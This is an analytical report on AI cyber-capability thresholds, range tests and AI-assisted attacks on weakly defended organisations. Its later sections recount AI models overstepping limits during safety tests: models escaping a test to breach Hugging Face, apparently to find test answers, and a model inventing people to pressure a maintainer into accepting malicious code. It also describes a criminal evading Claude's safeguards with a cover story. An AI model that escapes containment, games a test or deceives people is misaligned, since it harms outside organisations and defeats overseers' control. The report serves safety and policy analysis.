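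The failure rate is also less reassuring for the clinic. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. The attacker can start again the next evening at the clinic, but at the bank a clumsy first attempt would probably lead someone to block the attacker's access, so the later attempts might never happen.

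These results don't mean that the clinic has a three-in-ten chance of losing its records, because a real attacker must first get into the network, whereas AISI's test gave the model access from the start. The clinic may also have fewer machines than the test range, or different weaknesses, which could make the attack easier or harder. Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so most criminals had to wait for a comparable model.

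AISI also did not measure uplift, because it had no comparison group working without the model. Skilled people could already break into a network like this one, but with the model an attacker no longer needs 20 hours of an expert's time. A criminal group that has such experts may gain mostly speed. The gain could be very large for someone who has never known how to break in, but the test does not show how large.

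AISI had not tested Claude Mythos on a hardened network, so its results didn't show whether the model could reliably attack one. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, a news report from April, nevertheless said AISI had found that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". The article quoted AISI's caveat further down, but someone who read only the opening would have thought that hardened networks had withstood the model.

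### When a weak network becomes too easy

In April AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the most capable models. Its short puzzles were already close to that point. By May, Mythos Preview was solving the six longest puzzles every time, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. AISI promised ranges with active monitoring, real-time incident response, and software that detects attacks on individual machines.

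The results from the hardest of AISI's new ranges came out on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident in August and resumed most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

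GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of the runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

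The split between the models fits OpenAI's ratings. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High, but rated GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor Critical. Constantin reports that AISI thinks its results support the Critical rating for both. That view is somewhat at odds with Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

One reason for the difference may be that Zero Energy was not fully hardened. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the weaknesses that AISI acknowledged. The range had automatic protection on its machines, but it had no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents. One Windows protection was switched off for technical reasons, and the software lacked any patches issued from September 2026 onwards. A network configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had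 intended. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could get the models to do.

AISI has kept only part of its promise in this range, because the machines had some protection but no one actively defended them. The bank can still reasonably argue that the models have not yet faced a security team here, but good configuration alone should no longer reassure it much.

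Medium-sized organisations, which fall between the bank and the clinic, should probably worry most about the Zero Energy results. Many of them follow the official advice and buy the recommended software but have nobody to check its warnings. Zero Energy was similar in that respect, but it was small, had no real users and ran entirely on its own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. It also lacked the forgotten old systems that most real networks accumulate and that usually help attackers.

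### Who still tests the weak network?

AISI has good reasons to move to harder ranges. It advises a government that needs to know what the strongest models can do, and one more perfect score on an easy network would add little. The headline results in December, for the Astra models and for a new open-weight model, all came from the harder ranges. If this continues, AISI may stop publishing results on weakly defended networks just as more people become able to attack them.

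The clinic's danger depends much less on the strongest model in the world than on the cheapest one that is good enough to attack it, especially if anyone can download that model and remove its safeguards. An easy range like The Last Ones is useful for finding that model, even though an Astra model that can take over Zero Energy can very likely take over The Last Ones too. AISI used The Last Ones this way in July, when it found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones across its cyber tests.

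Open-weight models have since improved a lot. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model finished the hardest range. A model at that level can probably finish The Last Ones at least some of the time, though this is an inference from harder tests.

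The average cost of a successful takeover would be a more useful measure for the clinic. If a model that cost $46 a run, like GLM-5.2, finished three runs in ten, each success would cost its user about $150 on average. A second model with the same completion rate at $5 a run would bring that down to about $17. A table of completion rates would not show this change, although many more small organisations would have become worth attacking.

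### A trigger based on a weak target

Anterola and colleagues propose making The Last Ones part of a minimum cyber threshold for all companies. They want a standard that outsiders can check, so that no developer gains by choosing a weaker one. Their plan has several levels, and the highest is attacking hardened targets from start to finish. A model would reach the lowest level, and need stronger safeguards, if it could complete all of The Last Ones.

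The company thresholds in the previous section seldom describe a weak victim. The proposed threshold is based on one, and in April 2026 it would have triggered stronger safeguards for both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and introduced safeguards. Mythos Preview finished more runs than GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic restricted access to the model anyway, though no rule required it.

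To apply the rule, a tester would:

1. fix the number of runs in advance;
2. give the model 100 million tokens per run and the same software setup as every other model;
3. count the runs in which it finishes all 32 steps;
4. calculate a confidence interval, a range of true success rates that fit the count;
5. apply the trigger if the lower end of the interval is above zero.

Anterola and colleagues use an interval because ten runs are a small sample and they don't want the decision to depend on "a single noisy draw", meaning one lucky run. They calculate it with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard one for success rates. At the usual 95% level, the lower end is the success rate at which at least as many successes as were observed would occur only 2.5% of the time. For one success in ten runs, that rate *p* satisfies 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> = 0.025, so *p* is about 0.25%.

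| Runs finished, out of 10 | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 | 0.25% to 45% |
| 2 | 2.5% to 56% |
| 3 | 6.7% to 65% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |

The rule doesn't work as its designers intended. A single success puts the lower end of the confidence interval above zero, however many runs the tester does, because a model with a true success rate of zero could never succeed. The interval therefore has no effect on the decision, and in practice the rule is to act if the model ever finishes, even once by luck.

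For the rule to require reliability, its threshold would have to be above zero. If the lower end of the estimated success rate had to exceed 5%, a model would need to finish 3 of 10 runs, and 2 would not be enough. Whether GPT-5.5 crossed the threshold would then depend on whether one used AISI's count or OpenAI's. Someone would also have to justify choosing 5% over 3% or 10%, and Anterola and colleagues chose a yes-or-no rule to avoid that kind of argument.

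It may be better to treat one success as enough to meet the threshold. A model that has taken over a network once without help can do it, and an attacker can run it many times against many clinics. After a false alarm, the developer would take some extra precautions with a model that is nearly at that level anyway.

The more serious mistake is to miss a capable model. A model that succeeds in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of failing all ten and so not setting off the trigger. With 30 runs, that chance falls to about 4%. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5% because it failed all ten runs, but the first row of the table shows that ten failures are compatible with a rate as high as 31%. Since the rule lets developers fix the number of runs in advance, it should also set a minimum.

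Basing a common standard on one range is also risky. Mythos Preview's trouble with the office section of Cooling Tower shows how much a result can depend on a particular network's details. No one outside AISI had reproduced the results on The Last Ones when Anterola and colleagues wrote.

By December 2026 the leading closed models had almost certainly passed the lowest level, so that level could easily become a formality. The higher levels would reduce this problem, because developers could attach moderate safeguards to the lowest level and reserve costly safeguards for models that defeat hardened targets. Anterola and colleagues present the trigger as a prompt for closer scrutiny, not a ban on release. The trigger does not depend on their separate estimates of expected harm. Outside testers could already check the test result, but no authority could yet enforce the trigger across companies.

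The lowest level would matter most for the next cheap open-weight model. Its developer could not withdraw it after release, so the test would have to come first, with enough runs to detect a model that succeeds only one time in ten.

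## AI-assisted attacks on weakly defended organisations

AISI ran its tests on simulated networks, but criminals have been using AI models against real organisations since at least 2025, and many of the victims had weak defences. It is fairly easy to show that a model took part in these attacks, but much harder to show that the victims would have been safe without it, as the strong version of the complaint about thresholds requires.

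### A low-skilled attacker and 600 firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, so anyone who takes it over can often reach the machines behind it. The owners had left the firewalls' login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second check such as a code sent to a phone, so the attacker didn't need a software flaw.

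AWS believes the attacker was one person or a very small group, probably after money, with low to medium technical skill. They used AI models from at least two companies to plan attacks, write tools and sort through stolen settings. In several organisations they took the full database of login credentials. They also looked for backups, which often comes before an attack with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. AWS doesn't report that the attacker used ransomware, and it gives no figure for losses.

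The attacker gave up on better-protected systems and, in AWS's words, "simply moved on to softer targets". AWS found the attacker's working notes on an unsecured server. They record repeated failures against systems whose owners had installed patches or closed unneeded connections. The models had supplied technically accurate plans, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from what the plan assumed. Even in one organisation they had already entered, the attacker described the most important systems as "well-protected" and got no further.

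A threshold that applies only when a model can defeat a hardened target would not have covered this campaign. Even with AI help, the attacker could not defeat hardened targets, but the campaign did not depend on defeating them.

The figure of 600 is a count of devices, not organisations. Some groups of firewalls seemed to belong to a single large network or to a company that manages networks for its clients, so the number of organisations affected could be well below 600. However, one managed firewall may also protect several small clients.

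### Ransoms based on the victim's accounts

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to steal data and demand money in return for not publishing it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal found them largely by scanning the internet for exposed devices. The organisations also included a defence contractor and a financial institution, so not all were obviously weak.

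Claude took part in nearly every stage. It searched for ways into networks, helped collect passwords, disguised malicious software and made some of the decisions about which data to steal. It then analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand from each victim, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and a few were higher. Anthropic doesn't report how many victims paid.

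This attacker probably had some experience, since they gave Claude a file of their preferred methods. The file also included a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic concludes that a single operator can now have the impact of a whole criminal team. It banned the accounts and began building a detector for this kind of activity.

When a criminal bases a ransom on an organisation's own accounts, a poor organisation will tend to face a smaller demand, but that demand may take just as large a share of what it has. Ranking losses by dollar amount would hide this, as it does with Micronesia's disaster losses.

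### A hundred break-ins at $50 each

The best-documented campaign from the second half of 2026 was discovered because criminals left their control panels open to the internet. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre Fagerland (2026) of the security company NorForge found more than 20 such panels that were probably malicious. Cairn is a free program that directs AI agents towards a goal its user sets. Fourteen of the panels appeared to belong to one Chinese-language operation.

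That operation began on 25 September. By mid-October its agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and had succeeded at more than 100 companies, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Claims Journal, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). The operator had described their preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters and left the agents to work. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. The agents seem to have run on a mixture of DeepSeek's models and Claude Code. Fagerland estimated the cost at about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in.

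That estimate covers only the use of the models, not the operator's other expenses or the work of turning access into money. Reuters describes the operator as one hacker, but Fagerland refers to a group, so it isn't certain how many people were involved or how skilled they were.

The operator aimed at online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. A typical task specified sites with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, which excluded both the smallest shops and the largest. The companies breached included the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins, so the victims weren't simply poor and neglected organisations.

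But a large company can be weakly defended in places. Claims Journal reports that Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site run by one of its suppliers. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the attackers had reached only a separate site with product support information. Deere had no sign that the attackers had seen sensitive data. Two smaller businesses also confirmed break-ins. Most of the other victims didn't reply, and Reuters could not establish how much data the attackers took.

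Attackers using ARTEX, another free program for directing AI agents, have looked for similar gaps. In an alert republished by Little Apple Post (*FBI warning*, 2026), the FBI warned that ARTEX was particularly good at finding supplier portals, old services and other systems that get less attention than a company's main ones. South Korean officials believe that attackers used ARTEX against at least seven financial institutions, including some of the country's best-known banks, and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people (Smalley, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, 2026). The banks can presumably absorb the cost, but the customers whose incomes and borrowing histories leaked had no say in how well the banks protected their data.

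### How developers had rated the models

None of the accounts of these three campaigns gives the models' risk ratings. AWS doesn't name the models. Anthropic doesn't specify which version of Claude the extortionist used, and the reports on the Cairn campaign don't identify model versions either.

If the firewall attacker used an OpenAI model, OpenAI had not rated that model Critical, and had not rated it High during at least the first weeks of the campaign. Anthropic had removed its cyber threshold before the Cairn campaign, so the Claude model used there may not have been subject to one.

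Models without a top cyber rating have therefore very likely helped to harm weakly defended organisations. There is no evidence that a developer tested one of these models against a weak target, found the risk acceptable and turned out to be wrong.

### Frequency, loss and the victim's means

How attacks are spread between large and small organisations, or between rich and poor countries, depends on how attackers choose their victims. The firewall attacker scanned the internet for any device with a weak login. AWS found concentrations of victims in South Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, West Africa, Southeast Asia and Northern Europe, regions that include many poorer countries. The Cairn operator chose victims by their likely value, and they turned out to be shops in four rich countries. Neither campaign shows what is typical. AWS does not give the number of victims in each region or estimate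 how many such firewalls each region has, so readers cannot work out whether a firewall in West Africa was at greater risk than one in Northern Europe.

Better figures would still need careful reading, because "most affected" can mean at least three things. These meanings can give different answers, for example in a hypothetical country with 1,000 clinics and 10 banks.

| Measure | Clinics | Banks |
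|---|---|---|
| Attacks in a year, each on a different victim | 50 | 5 |
| Chance that any one of them is attacked | 5% | 50% |
| Loss per attack | $60,000 | $2 million |
| Total losses | $3 million | $10 million |
| Annual income of each | $600,000 | $1 billion |
| Loss per attack as a share of income | 10% | 0.2% |

Clinics suffer 91% of the attacks, but a given bank is ten times as likely to be attacked as a given clinic. Banks also lose more per attack and more in total. However, a bank loses 0.2% of a year's income, which may barely affect it, while a clinic loses 10%, which could force it to close. A government would therefore protect banks first if it wanted to reduce total losses, but clinics first if it wanted to prevent closures.

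Real reports seldom contain enough information for all of these calculations. The ransom demands in Anthropic's report, for example, don't measure victims' losses, because some victims may have refused to pay and others may have spent more on repairs than the criminal demanded. Figures for individuals are rare, but Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that attackers who targeted the programming platform OpenCode in October got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent their money. Forlini adds that some people lost as much as $1,700, which would be negligible for a large company but would leave some households struggling to pay the rent.

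Even the number of victims can be uncertain. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), dated 13 November, linked one attack on a backup service to "access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants" (customer accounts further down the supply chain). In the version that Little Apple Post republished six days later, the same attack had led only to "attempted sign-ins". The first wording suggests more than 2,000 breaches, but there may have been none if the sign-ins were only attempted.

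Official figures are often even vaguer. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that in early December the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some on state and local governments. "Numerous" doesn't show whether a small town is in more danger than a federal department.

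Counts of AI-assisted attacks probably miss many small victims, who may not know they were attacked. Records that attackers leave behind partly correct for this, because they can list victims who noticed nothing. But researchers mostly find the records of careless criminals, so this evidence is biased too. Much of the evidence also comes from companies that sell security products and have an interest in publicising the danger.

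### What the models added

Many of these attacks used old methods. People were guessing weak passwords long before language models existed, and a simple script can try the same few passwords on thousands of devices. A model may therefore have added very little to the first step of the firewall campaign, just as it added little in the earlier example of the clinic with a default password.

In that example, the attackers made the same number of attempts with and without the model, but a model can change that number. Suppose a novice working by hand has time to attack 20 such clinics in a month and gets into 17. With a model, the novice attacks 200 and gets into 190. The success rate rises by only 10 percentage points, well short of the example's 30-point threshold, but the number of victims grows elevenfold. A test that measures uplift per attempt would miss almost all of this harm, because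 it comes from extra attempts. A measure of expected harm would capture it, because it includes the number of attempts.

Lowering the cost of an attack has a similar effect. If hacking a shop would earn a criminal $200, the attack becomes worthwhile when its cost falls from $500 to $50. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told Forlini that running AI agents around the clock "fundamentally changes the economics of exploitation". The change matters most to small organisations that were protected mainly by not being worth attacking.

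OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* reports that criminals used the AI coding tool Cursor inside the networks of ten organisations in April and May 2026. Eyal Sela of Gambit Security, who studied six weeks of the criminals' session logs, thought the tool had probably made them "30, 40, 50 percent faster", according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. If they were 40% faster and limited only by time, they could attack ten organisations in the time they would otherwise have needed for seven. That is a serious increase, but it implies that most of the ten would have been attacked anyway, and the estimate is an expert's impression with no comparison group.

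AI seems to have contributed even less to a ransomware attack on a group of British schools in September. The attackers encrypted 37 machines and stole financial files. Investigators at the security company Bitdefender inferred that a person was choosing the tasks and a model was carrying out some of them, partly because a complete rewrite of a command arrived as quickly as a small correction. But *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compro* (Coker, 2026) quotes the investigators' view that nothing in the attack "needed skill or spend that these attackers did not already have". The schools were the kind of weakly defended victim that thresholds may overlook, but they would probably have suffered much the same attack without AI.

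The evidence that AI added skill is stronger in the other campaigns. The firewall attacker could not fix tools that failed or improvise when a plan went wrong, yet had a large collection of custom software. AWS thinks such a collection would once have required a bigger and more skilled team. In the Cairn campaign, the agents failed to get into one large company's main application, then found a related system by themselves and worked for hours to exploit a subtle weakness in it. This impressed Fagerland, who has nearly thirty years' experience in cybersecurity. Still, these judgements about what an attacker could not have done without AI are based only on what the attacker was seen to do.

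A controlled trial would give better evidence. Researchers could give novices a set of simulated clinic networks and a fixed amount of time, let a randomly chosen half use the model, and measure both how many networks each person gets into and the success rate per attempt. Researchers can't randomly assign real criminals, but if a criminal's records go back far enough, they can compare the number of victims per month before and after the criminal began using AI. Session logs can also show which problems the criminal tried and failed to solve before asking a model.

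Another approach is to see what happens when attackers lose their tools. If attacks fall sharply after a company bans a criminal's accounts, the model probably contributed something the criminal couldn't easily replace. Anthropic's account of the extortion case does not cover what the criminal did after the ban. ARTEX's developer withdrew the program in October, but copies were already circulating, and the FBI reported that attackers could still get it.

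Even if the attackers did depend on AI, stronger safeguards on one model might not have stopped them. The extortionist got help from Claude despite Anthropic's existing safeguards. The firewall attacker used at least two providers and might have turned to a third. On the ARTEX systems that researchers examined, DeepSeek's cheaper models were the most common, partly because they had no visible safeguards against requests presented as security testing. This supports the marginal-risk argument that strict rules for one company mostly move attackers to other providers. The extortion case is the most hopeful exception, because Anthropic could see the activity on its own service and would probably have spared some of the victims by catching it a few weeks earlier.

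A developer could also fairly point out that a second login check would have stopped most of the firewall break-ins at almost no cost, whatever model the attacker used. But each organisation needs someone who knows the login page is exposed and has time to change it, and automated scans will keep finding the organisations that lack such a person.

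## Outside organisations breached during AI tests

Criminals directed the attacks described so far. In 2026, AI models also broke into outside organisations during safety tests, although nobody had told them to attack anyone real. Marginal risk hardly matters in these cases, because there was no criminal who could have switched to another company's model, and the attacks would not have happened without the tests.

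### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models when they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test.

According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for several internal services and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. As a precaution, it advised users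 to replace the access tokens that let software into their accounts.

OpenAI (2026) reported that, besides breaching Hugging Face, the models had used four accounts on four other online services after finding the login details exposed on the internet. They also took over an application that did not require a login and belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company. Modal said that its own platform was not compromised.

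Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. The dates below come from the two companies' accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees a model using internet access it should not have |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test; they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that models have taken over an internal service, and takes the service offline |
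| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, without knowing whose models did it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
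| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the six days between the end of the break-in and OpenAI's alert, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of them.

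### What rating the models held

The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a rating for the research model. On 7 August it said it had assessed "previous models, including GPT‑5.6‑Sol" as High, but did not say whether these included the research model. That model was presumably rated High or not rated. Astra, whose early test results prompted the statement, was not involved in the breach.

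OpenAI's framework covers agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance in capability, and it leaves doubtful cases to the company's internal safety group. OpenAI described the research model as even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so there was a good case for assessing it.

The rating matters because most safeguards for a High model, apart from strong security controls, could wait until release, whereas a Critical model needed them during development. However, a model rated High for cybersecurity also needed safeguards against misalignment (acting against its developers' intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment". AI Lab Watch had pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category with this requirement.

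Whether the exception applied is disputed. In February, OpenAI argued that it covered only models that could also work independently for long periods. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models in the July breach worked for days, and that Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI could reply that a test of a model used by a few researchers is not a large-scale deployment. The framework does not specify how large a deployment must be to count as large-scale.

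### Was the threshold too high, or did OpenAI misapply its rules?

The case against the threshold is that OpenAI reserved compulsory development safeguards for models that could defeat hardened targets. A model that could break into an ordinary company, but not a hardened one, could still be rated High, and OpenAI could test it without the monitoring it used elsewhere. If the model then escaped, the ordinary company would have only its own defences.

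OpenAI's later decisions support this. OpenAI announced in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it now monitors the written reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during any test or reinforcement-learning run that involves tool use. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, so it has in effect moved this safeguard below the Critical threshold. It estimates that the same monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. This may be optimistic because OpenAI had improved the monitor using lessons from the breach.

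A threshold based on weaker targets would probably have required such monitoring earlier. GPT-5.5, an older model, had already taken over AISI's undefended company network in some of its runs. It would be hard to justify requiring a developer to halt work at that point, but much easier to justify requiring it to monitor its tests.

There is also good evidence that OpenAI failed to apply its own rules. Its technical report says the models successfully attacked "hardened production environments". If that description is right, the research model may already have met the Critical threshold, and the threshold's use of the word "hardened" does not explain the lower rating. Several experts told Nolan that the models seemed to meet the threshold. Johnson agreed, but noted that Critical requires unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and that those used here might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer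 Nolan's specific questions about the rating.

The missed warnings matter more than the definition of a hardened target. The framework lists a model's attempts to escape a container, a sealed-off part of a computer, as evidence that the model does not reliably follow its users' intentions. OpenAI staff saw similar behaviour in late May, and in late June they let the test continue. No change to the definition would have corrected that decision. OpenAI says the people leading the July response did not know about some of what colleagues had seen earlier, and that it has since set clearer rules on who can stop a test.

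A developer tests a model to find out which threshold it has reached, so safeguards that depend on the result also come too late to protect anyone from the test itself. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by calling for extra safeguards when the company forecasts that a model will reach the Critical threshold. But a forecast can be too low, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it underestimated these models.

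On balance, the breach resulted mainly from a failure to contain the test and respond to warnings, but the threshold made that failure easier. Under the framework, staff who saw a model rated High misbehaving in a test had no clear duty to add the safeguards that a Critical rating would have required.

### What OpenAI admitted

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". He said the company was strengthening its safety requirements as a result.

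One reason for the underestimate may be that the models worked together. OpenAI had meant them to attempt their tasks separately, but they shared discoveries and divided up the work. The company says this made them much more capable than any of them would have been alone. A rating based on single agents tested separately would not include that extra ability, whether the threshold referred to a bank or a clinic.

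OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework four weeks after it disclosed the breach. According to Axios, the company told reporters that its new safety measures were part of a wider tightening as models improve, and not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the company has also asked California to amend a state law, SB 53, to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. This duty might protect outsiders even when a developer has rated a model too low.

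### When the developer's containment is the only defence

In its framework, OpenAI anticipated that a model might get past the barriers around it. It warned that such a model could compromise the company's "ability to track and mitigate all other risks", which is a danger to OpenAI's oversight. The framework's account of Critical risk mentions attacks on military and industrial systems. Neither passage mentions ordinary companies that a model might reach during a test.

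Even if a developer's containment will almost certainly hold in any one test, a small chance of failure can add up over many tests, so the strength of outside organisations still matters. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to break-ins at real organisations. At the same rate, a million runs would include about 43 such runs, and the harm would depend on whom the models reached. The rate is only a rough guide, because the break-ins resulted from a particular mistake in how the tests were set up.

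Testing companies have made similar mistakes with other developers' models. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI models exploited a real internet domain on 29 July during a test by Irregular, which had mistakenly left internet access open. Meta disclosed a comparable case in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

### The UK institute's own incident

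AISI, whose cyber tests provided much of the evidence on undefended networks, disclosed in August that models had targeted outsiders during one of its own tests. The *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

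In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it says some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

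Unlike OpenAI's models, these had not escaped. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure their full ability. The barrier between the test and AISI's other systems held, and no model tried to break through it, but it did not protect the maintainer.

AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It also says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. Many open-source projects have only one or two unpaid maintainers, and a busy one might easily have approved the change.

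AISI does not develop these models, and its mistake did not depend on how OpenAI or Anthropic had rated them. A better-worded company threshold would probably not have prevented it, but a rule requiring any tester to consider who the model could reach before turning on internet access might have.

### A capable victim

Hugging Face is a poor example of a weakly defended organisation, because it responded to its breach in ways that a clinic relying on a part-time volunteer for IT could not. It noticed the intrusion within days, partly by using AI to sort through security alerts. It then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that usually takes days. Commercial AI services refused to process the attack records, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

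The models also seem to have chosen Hugging Face because it might hold the test answers, not because it looked easy to attack. A clinic has nothing that would help a model cheat on a hacking test. The Hugging Face breach therefore shows only a risk to outsiders, not a particular risk to weakly defended ones.

Anthropic's three incidents provide better evidence about weaker victims, though this evidence is mixed too. In one, the invented company in the test happened to share its name with a real one, and the model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Another victim was a security company, which is not an obvious weak target. In the third, a model that could not reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one using basic, well-known techniques, so it did in effect select its victim for being weak.

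The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when it checked its records in response to OpenAI's announcement. The two organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's cases come closer to supporting the strong form of the complaint, because at least one victim was weakly defended. But Anthropic's policy apparently had no cyber threshold at the time, so the harm did not result from a threshold set for better-defended victims. Anthropic also says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour.

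## Early access to models for defenders

Besides adding safeguards to a powerful model, a developer can protect people whose own defences are weak by releasing it in stages. Selected defenders get the model first, so that they can find and fix software flaws before attackers have a comparable one. If this works, a clinic becomes safer even if the developer never considered clinics when it set its thresholds.

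Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, explains why the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public. No developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, but many would soon be able to build a similar model, and one of them might release it without safeguards. Anthropic wanted defenders to use the time before other developers had such models, which OpenAI calls the "defender's window".

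Before a fix protects a user, someone must find, check and report the flaw, the software's maker must write a patch, and the user must install it. Staged release protects that user only if all these steps happen before attackers get a comparable model.

### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners on 2 June, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

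OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives verified defenders the company's ordinary models for common tasks, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work. By September, about 2,000 organisations and workspaces had access, including cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement.

On 3 September, the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended the programme to organisations with much less money. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity companies, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI's new scheme is for defenders with few resources, whereas Anthropic chose partners mainly by how many people an attack on them could harm.

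| | Project Glasswing | Daybreak for Frontline Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Fix widely used software at its source | Help essential services defend their own systems |
| Countries | More than 15 in the June group | United States first, then partner countries |
| Money | No total in the May or June report | $1 billion in credits, access, training and support, over six months |
| Staff help | Six outside firms check flaws in open-source software; a partnership supports its maintainers | Guided training and technical help |
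| Early results | Partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in about a month | No count of fixes in the launch announcement |

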